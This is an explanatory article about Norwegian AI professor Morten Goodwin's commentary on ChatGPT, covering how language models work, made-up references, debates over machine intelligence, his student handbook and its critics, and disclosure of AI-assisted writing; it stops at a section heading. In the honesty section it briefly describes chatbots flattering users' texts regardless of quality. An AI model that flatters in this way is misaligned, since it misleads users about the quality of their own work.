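# Morten Goodwin's public commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI

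## Who Morten Goodwin is and what ChatGPT changed

Morten Goodwin is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Agder (UiA) in southern Norway, and one of the researchers Norwegian journalists ask to explain ChatGPT. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Since then, Goodwin has talked and written about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. His subjects include how the technology works, whether it counts as intelligent, how students and writers should use it, and how it may affect jobs and public debate. Most of this commentary is in Norwegian.

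### Posts, research and a company

The fullest list of Goodwin's positions is in his University of Agder profile, last updated in September 2023. It lists him as a professor at the university, deputy head of its Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), and professor II, a part-time second professorship, at OsloMet in Oslo. According to the profile, he has a doctorate, more than 15 years in academia and over 200 peer-reviewed articles. He specialises in deep neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations and improve with training. In 2023 he won the NORA prize from the Norwegian AI research consortium for his contribution to the AI community, education and public communication.

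Digi.no's *Det er greit å bruke KI, så lenge du er ærlig* (2026) ("It is fine to use AI, as long as you are honest") and Rognsvåg's *Ut mot Trumps KI-omdøping* (2026) ("Against Trump's renaming of AI") show that Goodwin was still a professor at UiA in August and September 2026. CAIR's undated staff page lists him as its co-founder and deputy director, and as head of the university's applied AI group. His OsloMet post dates back to at least 2021, when LØRN's podcast lecture *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 1 introduction* (2021) introduced him as a professor at both UiA and OsloMet. There is no equally recent confirmation that he still holds the OsloMet post.

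Much of his research puts neural networks to practical use. His publications describe systems that spot wounds and lice on farmed salmon, detect when a person has fallen, and tell one pool frog from another by the pattern on its belly. With his UiA colleague Ole-Christoffer Granmo and others, he has also written many papers on the Tsetlin machine, a learning method whose rules a human can read, which is seldom true of a neural network. Some of his other work concerns misinformation on social media. He was also involved in chatbot research before ChatGPT, co-editing the proceedings of CONVERSATIONS, an international workshop on the subject, from its 2020 meeting onwards. The 2022 meeting took place in Amsterdam on 22 and 23 November, a week before ChatGPT came out. Little of his work is about building large language models, and he did not help make ChatGPT. He comments on it as an expert in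 the family of methods behind it.

Goodwin also gives about 100 popular presentations a year, according to his university profile, which describes his main concern as the potential of AI and the demystification of his field. Academics commonly supply such texts themselves, so this is probably also how he sees the job. A University of Agder publication list dated April 2024 includes talks to municipalities, the civil service, the police, the tourist trade and schools. Five of the titles begin with "The truth about artificial intelligence" (translated).

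He also has a commercial interest. According to the 2023 profile, he is co-founder and leading researcher of a firm called AI Experts. The company-data page *AI EXPERTS AS* dates the firm from 24 April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release. The firm has four shareholders and no employees, and in 2024 it took in 790,224 Norwegian kroner and lost 140,015. The page does not give the owners' full names, so the size of Goodwin's stake remains unconfirmed. The sums are small, but a firm with that name presumably benefits when organisations want to adopt AI, and readers may want to remember this when he recommends that they do.

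### His position before ChatGPT

Goodwin was a public voice on AI well before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. CAIR opened on 2 March 2017 with 14 researchers. University of Agder's *CAIR*, the centre's web page, gives its goal as developing algorithms that solve intellectual tasks better than humans, "seeking superintelligence". Two years after the opening, the digitalisation minister, Nikolai Astrup, came to visit while the government was preparing a national AI strategy. In his slides for the visit, *Innspel til regjeringas arbeid med nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* ("Input to the government's work on a national strategy for artificial intelligence"), Goodwin (2019) asked for more flexible research funding and for easier access to data for researchers, within privacy law. He also floated the idea of a large European computing centre for AI, comparable to CERN in physics,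 and suggested a location with "Norway?" (translated).

His book *AI: Myten om maskinene* ("AI: The myth of the machines") followed in 2020. Its publisher, Humanist forlag, summarizes the argument in its sales copy, *Myten om maskinene*. The publisher writes that hardly any technology attracts as many myths as AI. If the prophecies were right, robots would soon take everyone's job and autonomous weapons beyond human control would wipe us out, but the publisher calls most of this "fortunately fabrication" (translated).

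The blurb then says AI could already predict what people will buy before they have decided, help them find a partner, discover new kinds of antibiotics and work as a psychologist. It also lists failures: courtroom algorithms judged African Americans more harshly than others, some chatbots praised Nazism, and self-driving cars mistook people for plastic bags. It describes other abilities as fantasies, saying nobody had any idea how AI could become conscious, show signs of life or acquire even a simple moral compass.

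Goodwin mostly demystified fears about AI's future, while being generous about what it could already do. Saying that the AI of 2020 could "work as a psychologist" was a bold claim. He treated bias and error, rather than rebellion, as the real problem with the machines.

A year later the LØRN series, four lectures for people with no training in AI, had a similar aim. It was meant to debunk myths and show listeners that AI was already a big part of their everyday lives. In 2021 people still needed to be told this, but that was about to change.

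### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT was a web page where users could type a question or an instruction in ordinary language, get an answer in the same form, and ask follow-up questions. In slides from February, NTNU (2023), the university of science and technology in Trondheim, noted that OpenAI had launched it as a prototype. It quickly won attention for detailed, well-phrased answers on many subjects, but people noticed just as early that it was unreliable about facts. Ridderstrøm, in *Kunstig intelligens*, an entry in a web encyclopedia for library students, quotes figures of more than a million users within five days and 100 million monthly users within two months.

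ChatGPT ran on the language model GPT-3.5. In March 2023, OpenAI gave paying users a more advanced model, GPT-4, according to the University of Bergen's *Information about the use of Artificial Intelligence at the Faculty of Psychology*.

After ChatGPT, Goodwin's audiences already knew that AI was part of their lives, but they needed to know what it was. In the autumn of 2023, he spoke to about 300 people from IT companies and IT departments at an evening that the IT company Cegal hosted. Cegal's write-up, *Facing the AI Challenges head-on* (2023), describes AI as having gone within months from a technology working in the background to something everyone uses, from children making fantasy pictures to managers drafting strategies. Goodwin showed the audience a Space Invaders game that a journalist with no coding skills had made by prompting GPT.

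### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each word or part of a word is to come next in a text. Given the text "The capital of Norway is", the model converts it into numbers, runs those through its layers, and produces a probability for every word and part of a word in its vocabulary. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next word | Early in training | After training |
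|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Bergen | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| all other words together | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Training moves the model from the first column of figures to the second. The training program takes a sentence somebody has written, hides the next word, and compares the model's probabilities with the actual word. A common measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. If the model gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.04, the error is about 3.2. At 0.92, it is about 0.08. After each comparison, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have reduced the error, then moves on to the next piece of text. The figure for "Oslo" rises because so many texts have "Oslo" in that place, without anyone typing in a rule about capitals.

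GPT-3, the predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text from the web, books and Wikipedia, according to the University of Oslo seminar slides *Kunstig intelligens (AI) og store språkmodeller* ("Artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models").

Goodwin used this growth to explain to the Cegal audience why the breakthrough came when it did. According to the write-up, his slides began with Google's BERT from 2018, at about 100 million parameters, and reached 1.5 billion with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. His argument holds, since GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. But the write-up also gives GPT-4 100 trillion parameters, a widely circulated rumour; OpenAI never published a parameter count. The same passage wrongly states that Elon Musk released GPT-1, which was OpenAI's model, and describes models as "trained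 on" parameters, when parameters are what training adjusts. It is impossible to tell whether Goodwin or the editors made these errors.

The program writes by drawing one word from the list of probabilities, adding it to the text, and having the model compute a new list for the next word. It usually draws a likely word, but not always the most likely one. If it followed the invented figures above exactly, one answer in a hundred would name Bergen as the capital.

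A model with only this training continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of Norway?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Sweden?", because quiz questions follow one another. The University of Oslo slides list what OpenAI added to turn such a model into a chatbot. OpenAI first trained the model further on questions with answers. It then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters again based on people's reactions to the model's answers, so that the kinds of answers people prefer become more likely. Finally, it added a filter against inappropriate content. The chatbot still produces its answer one piece at a time, from probabilities.

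### Where the made-up references come from

The same operation causes hallucinations, the fault that Norwegian universities noticed first. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or made up. The standard academic example is a reference to an article that does not exist.

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for a research article on sleep and screen use among Norwegian teenagers. The reference has to start with a surname. The training text may contain the right article once or twice, or not at all, but it contains an enormous number of reference lists, and Hansen is a common name in the Norwegian ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the actual author's surname has a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.95 is spread over names that would look equally natural. The first word of the reference will then be wrong nineteen times out of twenty. If the model picks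 "Hansen", it doesn't go back and correct it. It continues with what usually follows: an initial, a recent year, a title with "sleep" and "adolescents" in it, a real journal, and a sensible volume and page range. Each piece is likely given the ones before it, but the model never looks the article up, and the ChatGPT of 2022 had no web search.

ChatGPT used this same procedure when it correctly named "Oslo" as Norway's capital. Its training text makes the true continuation the likely one in that case, but often not for a rarely cited article.

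University of Bergen's *Tools based on artificial intelligence in education* reports that ChatGPT, when asked who was rector of the university in 1955, answered Asbjørn Øverås. The right answer is Erik Waaler. The wrong answer is plausible, a Norwegian man's name, and a reader who did not already know the right one would have no reason to doubt it. Nord University's *ChatGPT*, a blog post about tests of 14 chatbots, reports that some of them invented facts and listed sources that do not exist. In his Cegal talk, Goodwin also discussed references that ChatGPT had made up to support its claims.

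### What there is to read

Goodwin's commentary from these years is hard to trace because it was mostly spoken. His hundred talks a year left behind at most their titles, and many entries in UiA's list from April 2024 lack even a title. In November 2023 he spent 110 minutes discussing the dangers and possibilities of AI with the researchers Inga Strümke, Olle Häggström and Klas Pettersen in an episode of the podcast Vett og vitenskap, *Om farer og muligheter med kunstig intelligens* (2023), which has no published transcript. Newspapers such as Aftenposten and Fædrelandsvennen may well hold more, but much of their journalism is behind a paywall.

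No dated statement by Goodwin from December 2022, ChatGPT's first month, has turned up in openly available text. For 2023 there is an article on AI in the civil service, which he wrote with Gjermund Lanestedt and Per-Arne Andersen for the journal *Stat & styring*, and Cegal's account of his talk. Cegal's account needs care, both because of its numbers and because the editors had ChatGPT write parts of it. A hasty reader could easily mistake those parts, which include the list of reasons for AI's breakthrough and the closing paragraph, for Goodwin's views.

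There are more entries for 2024, but most are just headlines. One, from an online article that UiA lists under Goodwin and Jan Pettersen, reads in translation, "I don't think exams will exist in five years". The headline credits the prediction to "researchers" without naming the speaker, so the quote can't be attributed to Goodwin.

Goodwin is much easier to quote from 2025 onward. His "KI-skole" (AI school), a series of practical articles in the higher education newspaper Khrono, began on 12 January that year, according to the University of Agder's *Courses*. *Problematisk håndbok i kunstig intelligens* ("Problematic handbook of artificial intelligence"; Holme and Espeland, 2026) counts 11 instalments and a book that grew out of them. The 2026 press interviews are also openly available, though Walter Wehus, a University of Agder employee, wrote the Digi.no article, which first appeared on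 the university's website.

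## Whether language models know what is true and whether they are intelligent

Two of Goodwin's statements about ChatGPT seem hard to reconcile. In the autumn of 2023, he told an IT audience that language models do not know the truth. Three years later, he wrote in his handbook that the intelligence in ChatGPT is as real as the reader's own. Both statements are partly right, for different reasons.

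### What he said about truth and morals

The earlier statement comes from his talk to ODA, a Norwegian network for women in technology, which Cegal wrote up on 5 October 2023. According to Cegal's paraphrase, Goodwin stressed that language models have no built-in morals or ethics and "don't even know the truth". In an adjacent quotation, unattributed but evidently his, he says that ChatGPT "is trained to hold a conversation", so it sometimes answers correctly, but it is often hard to tell what is true from what is mixed up.

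This seems to be the only explanation of the point from 2023 or 2024 that is still openly available as text. He returned to the subject in early 2025, in the fifth part of the KI-skole, which UiA lists as "How artificial intelligence can fool you" (translated).

Other academics described the problem in similar terms in 2023. The University of Oslo slides put "knowledge" in quotation marks, using it to mean the sum of all the texts a model has trained on, and say that a model does not know what it knows or doesn't know. Van Roy (2023), of the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, went further in *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'*, arguing that a language model contains no notion of truth at all, because it combines texts by similarity of form and attaches no meaning to them. Fixing this would require the model to build a picture of the world during training, which Van Roy did not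 think would be easy.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object even to the word "hallucination". They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether the words are true. They argue that ChatGPT's false statements are bullshit. This fits Goodwin's remark about conversation, since a program built to keep a conversation going can do so with true or false sentences.

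If knowing the truth means having a store of checked facts, the claim is right about the ChatGPT of 2022, which looked nothing up. It is also right that training a model to predict the next word rewards whatever people usually write, true or not. But the claim goes too far if it means that nothing in the model distinguishes a reliable answer from a doubtful one.

OpenAI had already published evidence on this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, half a year before the talk. The company gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions and compared the probability the model assigned to its answers with how often those answers were right. Before the training that made the model a chatbot, the two matched closely, so that roughly 80% of the answers with a probability of about 80% were correct. After that training, the match was clearly worse. The model therefore had usable information about how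 likely it was to be wrong, and teaching it to converse damaged some of that information. This supports Goodwin's point about conversation more than his point about truth.

The remark about morals needs a similar qualification, because a model picks up attitudes from its training text. The Oslo slides list this among the ethical problems, along with bias. Next-word prediction itself includes no means of telling right from wrong, however, and the sales copy for Goodwin's 2020 book had already stated that nobody knew how to give AI even a simple moral compass.

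OpenAI then added training based on human judgements. DNV's *Natural language processing (NLP)*, a web page from the Norwegian risk management company, explains that people can score answers as good or bad even when nobody could write a formula for the scoring. The training uses those scores to make harmful, untruthful or biased answers less likely. Goodwin's "built-in" is defensible if it refers to the prediction method alone. But anyone who concluded from the talk that ChatGPT was morally neutral would have been mistaken, because its answers reflected the moral preferences of OpenAI and the people who did the scoring.

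### The numbers on the slides

The table sets the parameter counts from Goodwin's slides, as the write-up gives them, against the developers' own figures.

| Model | Release | Parameters in Cegal's account | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 110 million | 117 million |
| BERT | October 2018 | 100 million | 110 million |
| BERT Large | October 2018 | 350 million | 340 million |
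| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 100 trillion | undisclosed |

The first four rows are fine as round numbers, but the write-up places GPT-1 a few months after BERT, when it came out four months before. It also credits GPT-1 to Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 but left its board in February 2018, before the model came out. These errors may well be the reporter's, since they are easy to make when summarising someone else's slides.

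The last row is the serious one. The write-up calls GPT-4 "almost 67,000 times larger than GPT-2", and the division is correct:

100,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,500,000,000 ≈ 66,667

The number on the left, 100 trillion, is unconfirmed. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 from its technical report, citing competition and safety. The figure goes back at least to August 2021, when Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would be about that big, "from talking to OpenAI". OpenAI did not finish training the model until a year later. In the months before its release, a chart spread on social media showing GPT-3 as a small dot and GPT-4 as an enormous circle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the chart "complete bullshit" in January 2023, well before Goodwin's talk.

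A rough calculation also makes the figure look unlikely. At two bytes per parameter, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes. The big AI chips of the time held 80 gigabytes each, so it would have taken 2,500 of them just to hold one copy of the model.

Goodwin's argument that growth in model size mattered doesn't depend on GPT-4, since the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is large enough to support it. But growth may not explain ChatGPT. DNV estimates that the chatbot has around 20 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and says training on human feedback set it apart. OpenAI has not confirmed that number either. If it is roughly right, ChatGPT's training in conversation made the difference, rather than its size.

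Cegal's article presents sound figures, a correct piece of arithmetic and a rumour in the same confident tone. Goodwin had warned his audience about this mixture in ChatGPT's answers.

### Made-up references in 2026

The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the practical part of what Goodwin said still holds. A reader still can't tell from the tone of a single answer whether it is a guess. Made-up references also still get past people who should catch them. Dæhlen (2026), in *Slår alarm* ("Sounding the alarm"), reports that researchers are fooled by research that AI has invented. The Danish professor Christian Bjørnskov was astonished to find his own name in the reference list of a Norwegian study. Most readers have no such personal reason to notice a false entry.

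### "Just as real"

The source for Goodwin's claim about intelligence is two short quotations in the critical article by Holme and Espeland of Kristiania University College in Oslo. On page 19 of the handbook, Goodwin writes that AI is not "an opposite to human intelligence" and that the intelligence that arises in ChatGPT "is exactly as real as the intelligence that arises in me and you" (both translated). Holme and Espeland say he states this as fact without arguing for it.

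An argument can still be pieced together with the help of what he told Rognsvåg in September 2026. "There are degrees of intelligence," he said then (translated), and today's AI has a narrow kind, for certain tasks such as writing and recognising images. The steps would go something like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to carry out tasks of this sort, and it comes in degrees.
2. ChatGPT carries out some of them.
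3. The word "artificial" describes where the ability came from, and does not make it a fake or an opposite of the human kind.
4. So the intelligence in ChatGPT is as real as ours, even if there is less of it or it covers less ground.

Only the end of the third step and the main part of the fourth come from page 19. The first step is a guess at what he takes for granted, and all the other steps depend on it.

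On the third step, Goodwin evidently thinks artificial intelligence is like artificial light, which is real light that a person can read by, and not like an artificial flower, which is not a real flower. Donald Trump had just made a similar point when he ordered US federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", complaining that "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake when it wasn't. Goodwin opposed the new name because calling AI super does not make it more intelligent. But he could accept that the intelligence is real without accepting that it is superhuman.

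Describing the chatbot's intelligence as "narrow" is the weaker part of what Goodwin told Rognsvåg, because the same chatbot can do quite different tasks. It can write a computer game, as in his own 2023 talk, and propose research hypotheses, as in an exercise in his handbook.

Holme and Espeland call the page 19 claim so oversimplified that it borders on incorrect. They write that ChatGPT has no inner life, feelings or consciousness. A blogger at Nord University takes a similar view. Nord universitet's *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026) ("The importance of precision in the AI debate") describes chatbots as statistical text generators that seem intelligent but do not understand as humans do. A later post, Nord universitet's *KI er ikke en ny livsform* (2026) ("AI is not a new form of life"), responds to Professor Jarle Breivik's suggestion that AI is a new form of life. The blogger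 replies that a system is not alive just because its results look intelligent, and that AI systems have no consciousness, feelings or pain.

All this could be true and Goodwin's claim could still hold, as long as intelligence means performance. A program can seem to be in pain without being in pain, but if it writes a game and the game runs, it has written a working game. The objection about consciousness succeeds only if nothing can be intelligent without being conscious, and Holme and Espeland do not argue for that premise, just as Goodwin does not argue for his. The earlier Nord post also quotes a saying credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever a computer can't do yet. Taken as a definition, this would rule out machine intelligence in advance.

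Holme and Espeland also read "as real as" as "the same as". Goodwin didn't write that, although "exactly" and "in me and you" certainly suggest it. A first-year student is unlikely to notice the difference.

Their point about truth is harder to answer. They write that ChatGPT has no settled relation to truth, which is a serious problem in a field whose core value is the search for it. Goodwin told the ODA network something very similar in 2023. He can believe this and still consider ChatGPT intelligent, since intelligent people can be unreliable too. A quick, articulate person may bluff when they don't know something. But if judging one's own answers is part of intelligence, a model that makes up a reference as smoothly as it gives a real one lacks an ability that matters a good deal in a university.

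Holme and Espeland say students already trust ChatGPT's answers too much, and fear that students will trust them even more if a professor assures them that ChatGPT is really intelligent. They do not measure this effect, but the worry is reasonable, since people commonly take intelligence as a sign of reliability.

Goodwin's other comparison from 2026 could lower such expectations. He told Digi.no that nobody blames the hammer if a house ends up crooked because the carpenter used it wrongly. This point is about responsibility and is compatible with page 19. But the comparison is limited, because a carpenter can usually see where the hammer has landed, while a student who gets a false answer from ChatGPT may have used it exactly as intended and have no way of noticing the error.

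## How students, teachers and writers should use AI

Within months of ChatGPT's release, examiners were finding made-up references in students' exam papers. In the spring of 2023, Norwegian universities annulled the exams of three students for cheating with AI chatbots and excluded them for two semesters. Two were at the University of Oslo (UiO) and one was at Goodwin's university, UiA. Framtida.no's *Tre studentar felt for fusk med ChatGPT i vår* ("Three students found guilty of cheating with ChatGPT this spring") takes the count from Khrono, which collected figures from 13 institutions. Seven more students were under suspicion. UiA also found a fourth student guilty of cheating, but could not determine whether the student had used AI or cheated in some other way.

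The examiners became suspicious because the papers combined halting Norwegian with complicated sentences. The faculties thought the papers were structured like ChatGPT answers. The references seemed random and irrelevant, and several of the sources did not exist.

Only the last of these clues is worth much by itself, because anyone can look up a reference. Many honest students write halting Norwegian, especially if it is their second language. The language clue has also become less useful because chatbots now write much better Norwegian. Three cases across 13 institutions are weak evidence of how many students cheated that spring, since examiners mostly caught the ones who did it clumsily.

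Goodwin's views on exams, bans and detection in 2023 and 2024 are unclear, because the 2024 headline about exams disappearing within five years does not name the speaker.

### The AI school

By January 2025 Goodwin was teaching Khrono's readers to use AI. UiA's course page lists the first six parts of the KI-skole. Part one, on 12 January, was about everyday uses, and part two, on 22 January, was about how to "talk" to AI. Part three covered the most useful tools, and part four covered language editing, illustrations and presentations. Judging by the titles, part five was the first devoted to a warning, about being fooled by AI. Part six, on 10 March, was about making AI "the researcher's personal assistant" (translated).

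This kind of advice dates quickly, especially a list of the best tools. When the newspaper Khrono restarted the series, in May 2026 or earlier, it wrote that even Goodwin was overwhelmed by how fast AI had developed over the past year.

Holme and Espeland describe an exercise on pages 116 and 117 of the handbook, which grew out of the series. Goodwin asks readers to find relevant research articles, upload them to ChatGPT and have it propose research hypotheses. Suppose a student uploads five articles on sleep and screen use among teenagers. The program adds their text to the student's request, so the model can draw on five real articles and is less likely to make one up. It might propose that teenagers who charge their phones outside the bedroom sleep longer. The student still has to find out whether somebody has already tested this, and whether the five articles support it or only mention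 phones and bedrooms.

Other prompts in the book give the chatbot a role, such as "the world's best teacher" (translated). Those words also become part of the text that the model continues, so they can make an explanation more patient or better organised, but they add no facts. Holme and Espeland complain that Goodwin never explains this, and a beginner could think that the instruction makes the answers more reliable. But they go too far when they add that a language model is never better than its training material, because a student who uploads an article gives the model material that may not have been in its training.

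### The dispute over the handbook

Holme and Espeland welcome the idea of a handbook for students and staff, and credit Goodwin with creative suggestions and a solid list of tools. Their complaint is that he has a lot to say about how to use AI and little about whether one should. They support it with page references:

| Page | What Goodwin writes about | Holme and Espeland's objection |
|---|---|---|
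| 50 | Having ChatGPT write a reflection text | Plagiarism, if a student hands it in |
| 70 | Having AI analyse datasets | Does not mention privacy law |
| 78–79 | Uploading research articles, survey data or whole books | Breach of copyright law |
| 116–117 | Uploading articles to get hypotheses | Breach of copyright law, and no discussion of learning |
| 130 | Copyright as "a legal challenge" (translated) | Too mild, and later than most of the uploading advice |
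| 190 | Uploading 5–10 articles to NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about documents | Breach of copyright law |
| 317 | "Distance from learning" (translated) | Comes three pages before the end |

Goodwin's reply in Forskerforum, a magazine for Norwegian researchers, appeared under the headline "Showing what AI can do is not encouraging cheating" (translated). This is a fair but incomplete answer to the objection about page 50. Having ChatGPT write a reflection text becomes cheating only when someone hands it in as their own. The book is also for teachers, who need to see how easily a chatbot writes such a text before they decide to grade one. But Kristiania sometimes uses reflection notes when it sets grades, and a student there who followed the exercise and submitted the result would risk a cheating case. A warning sentence on page 50 would have prevented the misunderstanding. The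 headline concerns only cheating, so it doesn't show how Goodwin answers the points about copyright and privacy.

On copyright, Holme and Espeland state flatly that the examples are breaches of Norwegian law. That is too sweeping, because it depends on what the reader uploads:

- A student's own draft report raises no copyright problem. Nor do the many research articles that carry an open licence allowing anyone to copy them.
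- An article behind a paywall or a published textbook is riskier. Norway's Copyright Act generally reserves copying for the rights holder. It allows single copies of published works for private use, but it is doubtful that this covers a copy on a commercial company's servers, and a researcher who uploads an article for work can hardly call the use private. The library's contract with the publisher may forbid it as well.

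Goodwin writes that he uploaded the handbook itself to ChatGPT, and that it could just as well have been any published textbook a student has as a PDF. But he wrote the handbook, whereas the student would be uploading someone else's work. Holme and Espeland are right that readers needed to know about this difference before page 78, even though some of the uploads they condemn are legal. Skogvoll supports the general worry in *KI*, a 2024 set of slides for UiO's teaching centre in science and technology, warning that students who use AI can break the law or cheat without knowing it.

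Their privacy objection is better founded. Norway applies the EU's data protection regulation, which covers any information about an identifiable person. Deleting the names is often not enough. If a survey of 25 employees records age, sex and job title, and only one of them is a 61-year-old male librarian, his answers are still personal data. A student who uploads the file to ChatGPT gives those answers to an outside company, quite possibly without a legal basis. UiO's *Kunstig intelligens og utdanning ved ISV*, a 2024 report from the university's political science department, also lists the privacy rules among the challenges of AI. A section on analysing datasets is the obvious place to mention them.

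UiO warns students that they can miss out on valuable learning if they let the tool do the work, since writing and editing their own text is often part of coming to understand a subject. A student who has ChatGPT write a reflection skips the reflecting, whether or not the text is graded. According to the headline of Forskerforum's review of the handbook, Goodwin shows how language models can relieve busy students, teachers and researchers. Having a model format a reference list is useful, but a student who has it do the analysis defeats the purpose of the course.

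Some of Goodwin's examples do serve learning. On page 130, he describes a student who uploads the textbook a few weeks before the exam in order to improve. This could be a good way to study if the student asks for practice questions and explanations of difficult passages. Even the hypothesis exercise gets some support from Nord universitet's *Studenters «KI-strategi» eller «promt kompetanse»* (2026) ("Students' 'AI strategy' or 'prompt competence'"). The blogger, who teaches informatics, is happy for students to generate ideas and test hypotheses with chatbots if they have read the syllabus first. Students who haven't read it will not notice when the chatbot makes things up, and cannot give it the criteria it needs for a useful answer.

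That condition would fix much of what is wrong with the handbook. It also agrees with the view of the government-appointed committee on AI in higher education (Utvalget om KI i høyere utdanning). The committee's *Foreløpige vurderinger* (2025) ("Preliminary assessments") holds that whether a use of AI is suitable depends on the aims of higher education, above all learning. A handbook organised this way would begin with what the student is supposed to learn and only then turn to the choice of tool.

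Goodwin puts the chapter on ethics and pitfalls at the end of the book, which Holme and Espeland see as typical of it. Another introduction to AI on UiA's course page, from March 2025, covers such topics earlier. Of its five main parts, the second covers privacy, bias and false information and the third covers academic integrity, both before the "cool tools".

### Honesty and traffic lights

Goodwin has a simpler rule for writers in general. He told Digi.no in August 2026 that it is fine to use the technology, "at least as long as one is honest about it" (translated). Someone who has had AI polish the language can simply write that they have. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* ("Artificial intelligence in schools"), a report by Marti, Rønning and Johansen (2026) for the Norwegian Directorate for Education, for example, has a one-line note that its cover illustration was made with the help of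 AI.

An episode of the podcast *Kunstig intelligens* prompted the interview. Forskning.no's *Stadig flere lar KI skrive for seg. Bør vi skamme oss?* (2026) ("More and more people let AI write for them. Should we be ashamed?") also covers the episode. In it, Goodwin and Elisabeth Austad Asser, an associate professor at UiA with a doctorate in AI and ethics, rated uses of AI as green, yellow or red. They gave green to checking spelling and finding weaknesses in one's own text, and yellow to summarising an article that one ought to have read. They gave red to having AI write the first draft of a personal speech. They thought using it for a scientific text was worse, and having it write an opinion piece was worst of all. Goodwin said that an opinion piece should be the writer's own opinion, and that it no longer is if the language model writes it.

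These colours don't follow from the honesty rule. A confirmation speech written by ChatGPT would get a red light even if the speaker told the guests. So the "at least" in Goodwin's sentence matters, because honesty is necessary but not always enough.

Asser adds that writers and readers have what she calls a contract. People who listen to a speech expect the speaker to have something sincere to say, and a speaker who got it from a language model has broken the contract. Readers of a user manual only expect help getting the product working, so it matters much less who wrote it. This explains the order of the colours fairly well. The more a text is supposed to contain the writer's own thinking, the less of it a chatbot can write. Disclosing the use of AI removes the deception, but the text still lacks the writer's own thinking.

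Asser adds that people get worse at whatever they do less of, including writing and thinking. The chatbot also praises the speech regardless of its quality, a tendency known as sycophancy, so the user easily believes that it turned out well. Training on human ratings encourages such praise if people rate flattering answers highly.

Goodwin would presumably have to give the reflection text on page 50 a red light on his own scale if a student meant to hand it in, because it is both personal and academic. His August interview therefore contains much of what Holme and Espeland found missing from the handbook.

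A student who honestly reports using AI has still broken the rules if the course forbids that use. According to the UiO political science report, lecturers should specify what is allowed. Students can use AI to improve grammar, find literature, brainstorm or write code if the course permits it.

Even language editing, Goodwin's example of something one can simply declare, can cause problems for writers. Stærk (2026), in *KI i tekst er som vann i ølet* ("AI in text is like water in beer"), describes two Norwegian cases. Lars Fr. H. Svendsen had fed old lecture notes to ChatGPT and asked it to simplify the language of his book on Trump and the philosophers. The detection program Pangram put the result at 78% AI-written. Sylo Taraku, who says he used AI for quality control and language editing, postponed his book after a check of the manuscript gave 18%. Both were surprised at how many traces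 the AI had left.

Stærk warns that AI detectors have the same limitations as other AI, so the percentages are only estimates. But if the authors were surprised, they could not have described their use accurately beforehand, however honest they were. "AI edited the language" can mean a few commas or most of the sentences. Stærk thinks the right amount of AI in a text is zero. That rule is easy to understand, but it would also exclude the help that Goodwin and Asser approve of. A more precise disclosure would keep the benefit of that help, for example "ChatGPT rewrote my lecture notes, and I checked each chapter against them".

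Goodwin also thinks that shame is the wrong response to AI use, though he sometimes feels it himself. Many readers now take the long dash as a sign of AI. Goodwin told Digi.no that he has stopped using it even though he likes it, but Asser still uses it.

The new official report on AI in higher education, NOU 2026:14, addresses hidden use among examiners. Forskerforum's *Vil forby KI-sensur* ("Wants to ban AI grading") reports that the committee wants universities to write a ban on AI grading into examiners' contracts. The committee thinks systems that often grade as well as academics can already be built, but objects that their judgements can be hard to check. It also cites two trials in which the AI avoided both the top and the bottom grades. Two UiO researchers, Stefan Schauber and Gunnar Rye Bergersen, laughed when they heard of the ban. Schauber said it came five years too late, since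 many teachers already check student papers with AI, and Bergersen asked whether somebody would be going through their computers. A rule based on honesty would also be hard to enforce, because people readily disclose their AI use when doing so has no consequences for them, but an examiner would be admitting a breach of contract.

### Whose fault is the crooked house?

Asser agrees with Goodwin that a carpenter who builds a crooked house can't blame the hammer. But she told Digi.no that the hammer does not tell the carpenter where to put the nail. A language model is never entirely neutral and reflects a view of the world that the user is not aware of. It was trained on novels and blog posts but also on propaganda and hate speech, and it can repeat old prejudices, for instance about women.

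As an example, she read out a confirmation speech by ChatGPT that called the young person wise, caring and full of possibilities. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone had told ChatGPT this about a real teenager, so the praise apparently came from the model. An uncle in a hurry might well have kept it, leaving the model to determine what the speech said, whereas in the hammer comparison the user decides what to do with the tool.

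Engen (2026), in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"), makes the more radical objection that AI is not a tool at all, because tools are predictable and do not behave arbitrarily. He counts calculators and ultrasound machines as tools, so he is not objecting to advanced technology. He has a point about predictability, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice.

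Goodwin's point was that the user is responsible, and neither objection changes that. The uncle chose to use ChatGPT and could have changed every word. If anything, an unpredictable aid that makes suggestions needs more checking than a hammer does. But the comparison is misleading when it implies that the user is always at fault. If a model consistently describes girls as caring and boys as brave, the company that trained it shares the blame, as a manufacturer would for a spirit level that showed a slope as flat.

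### AI in primary school

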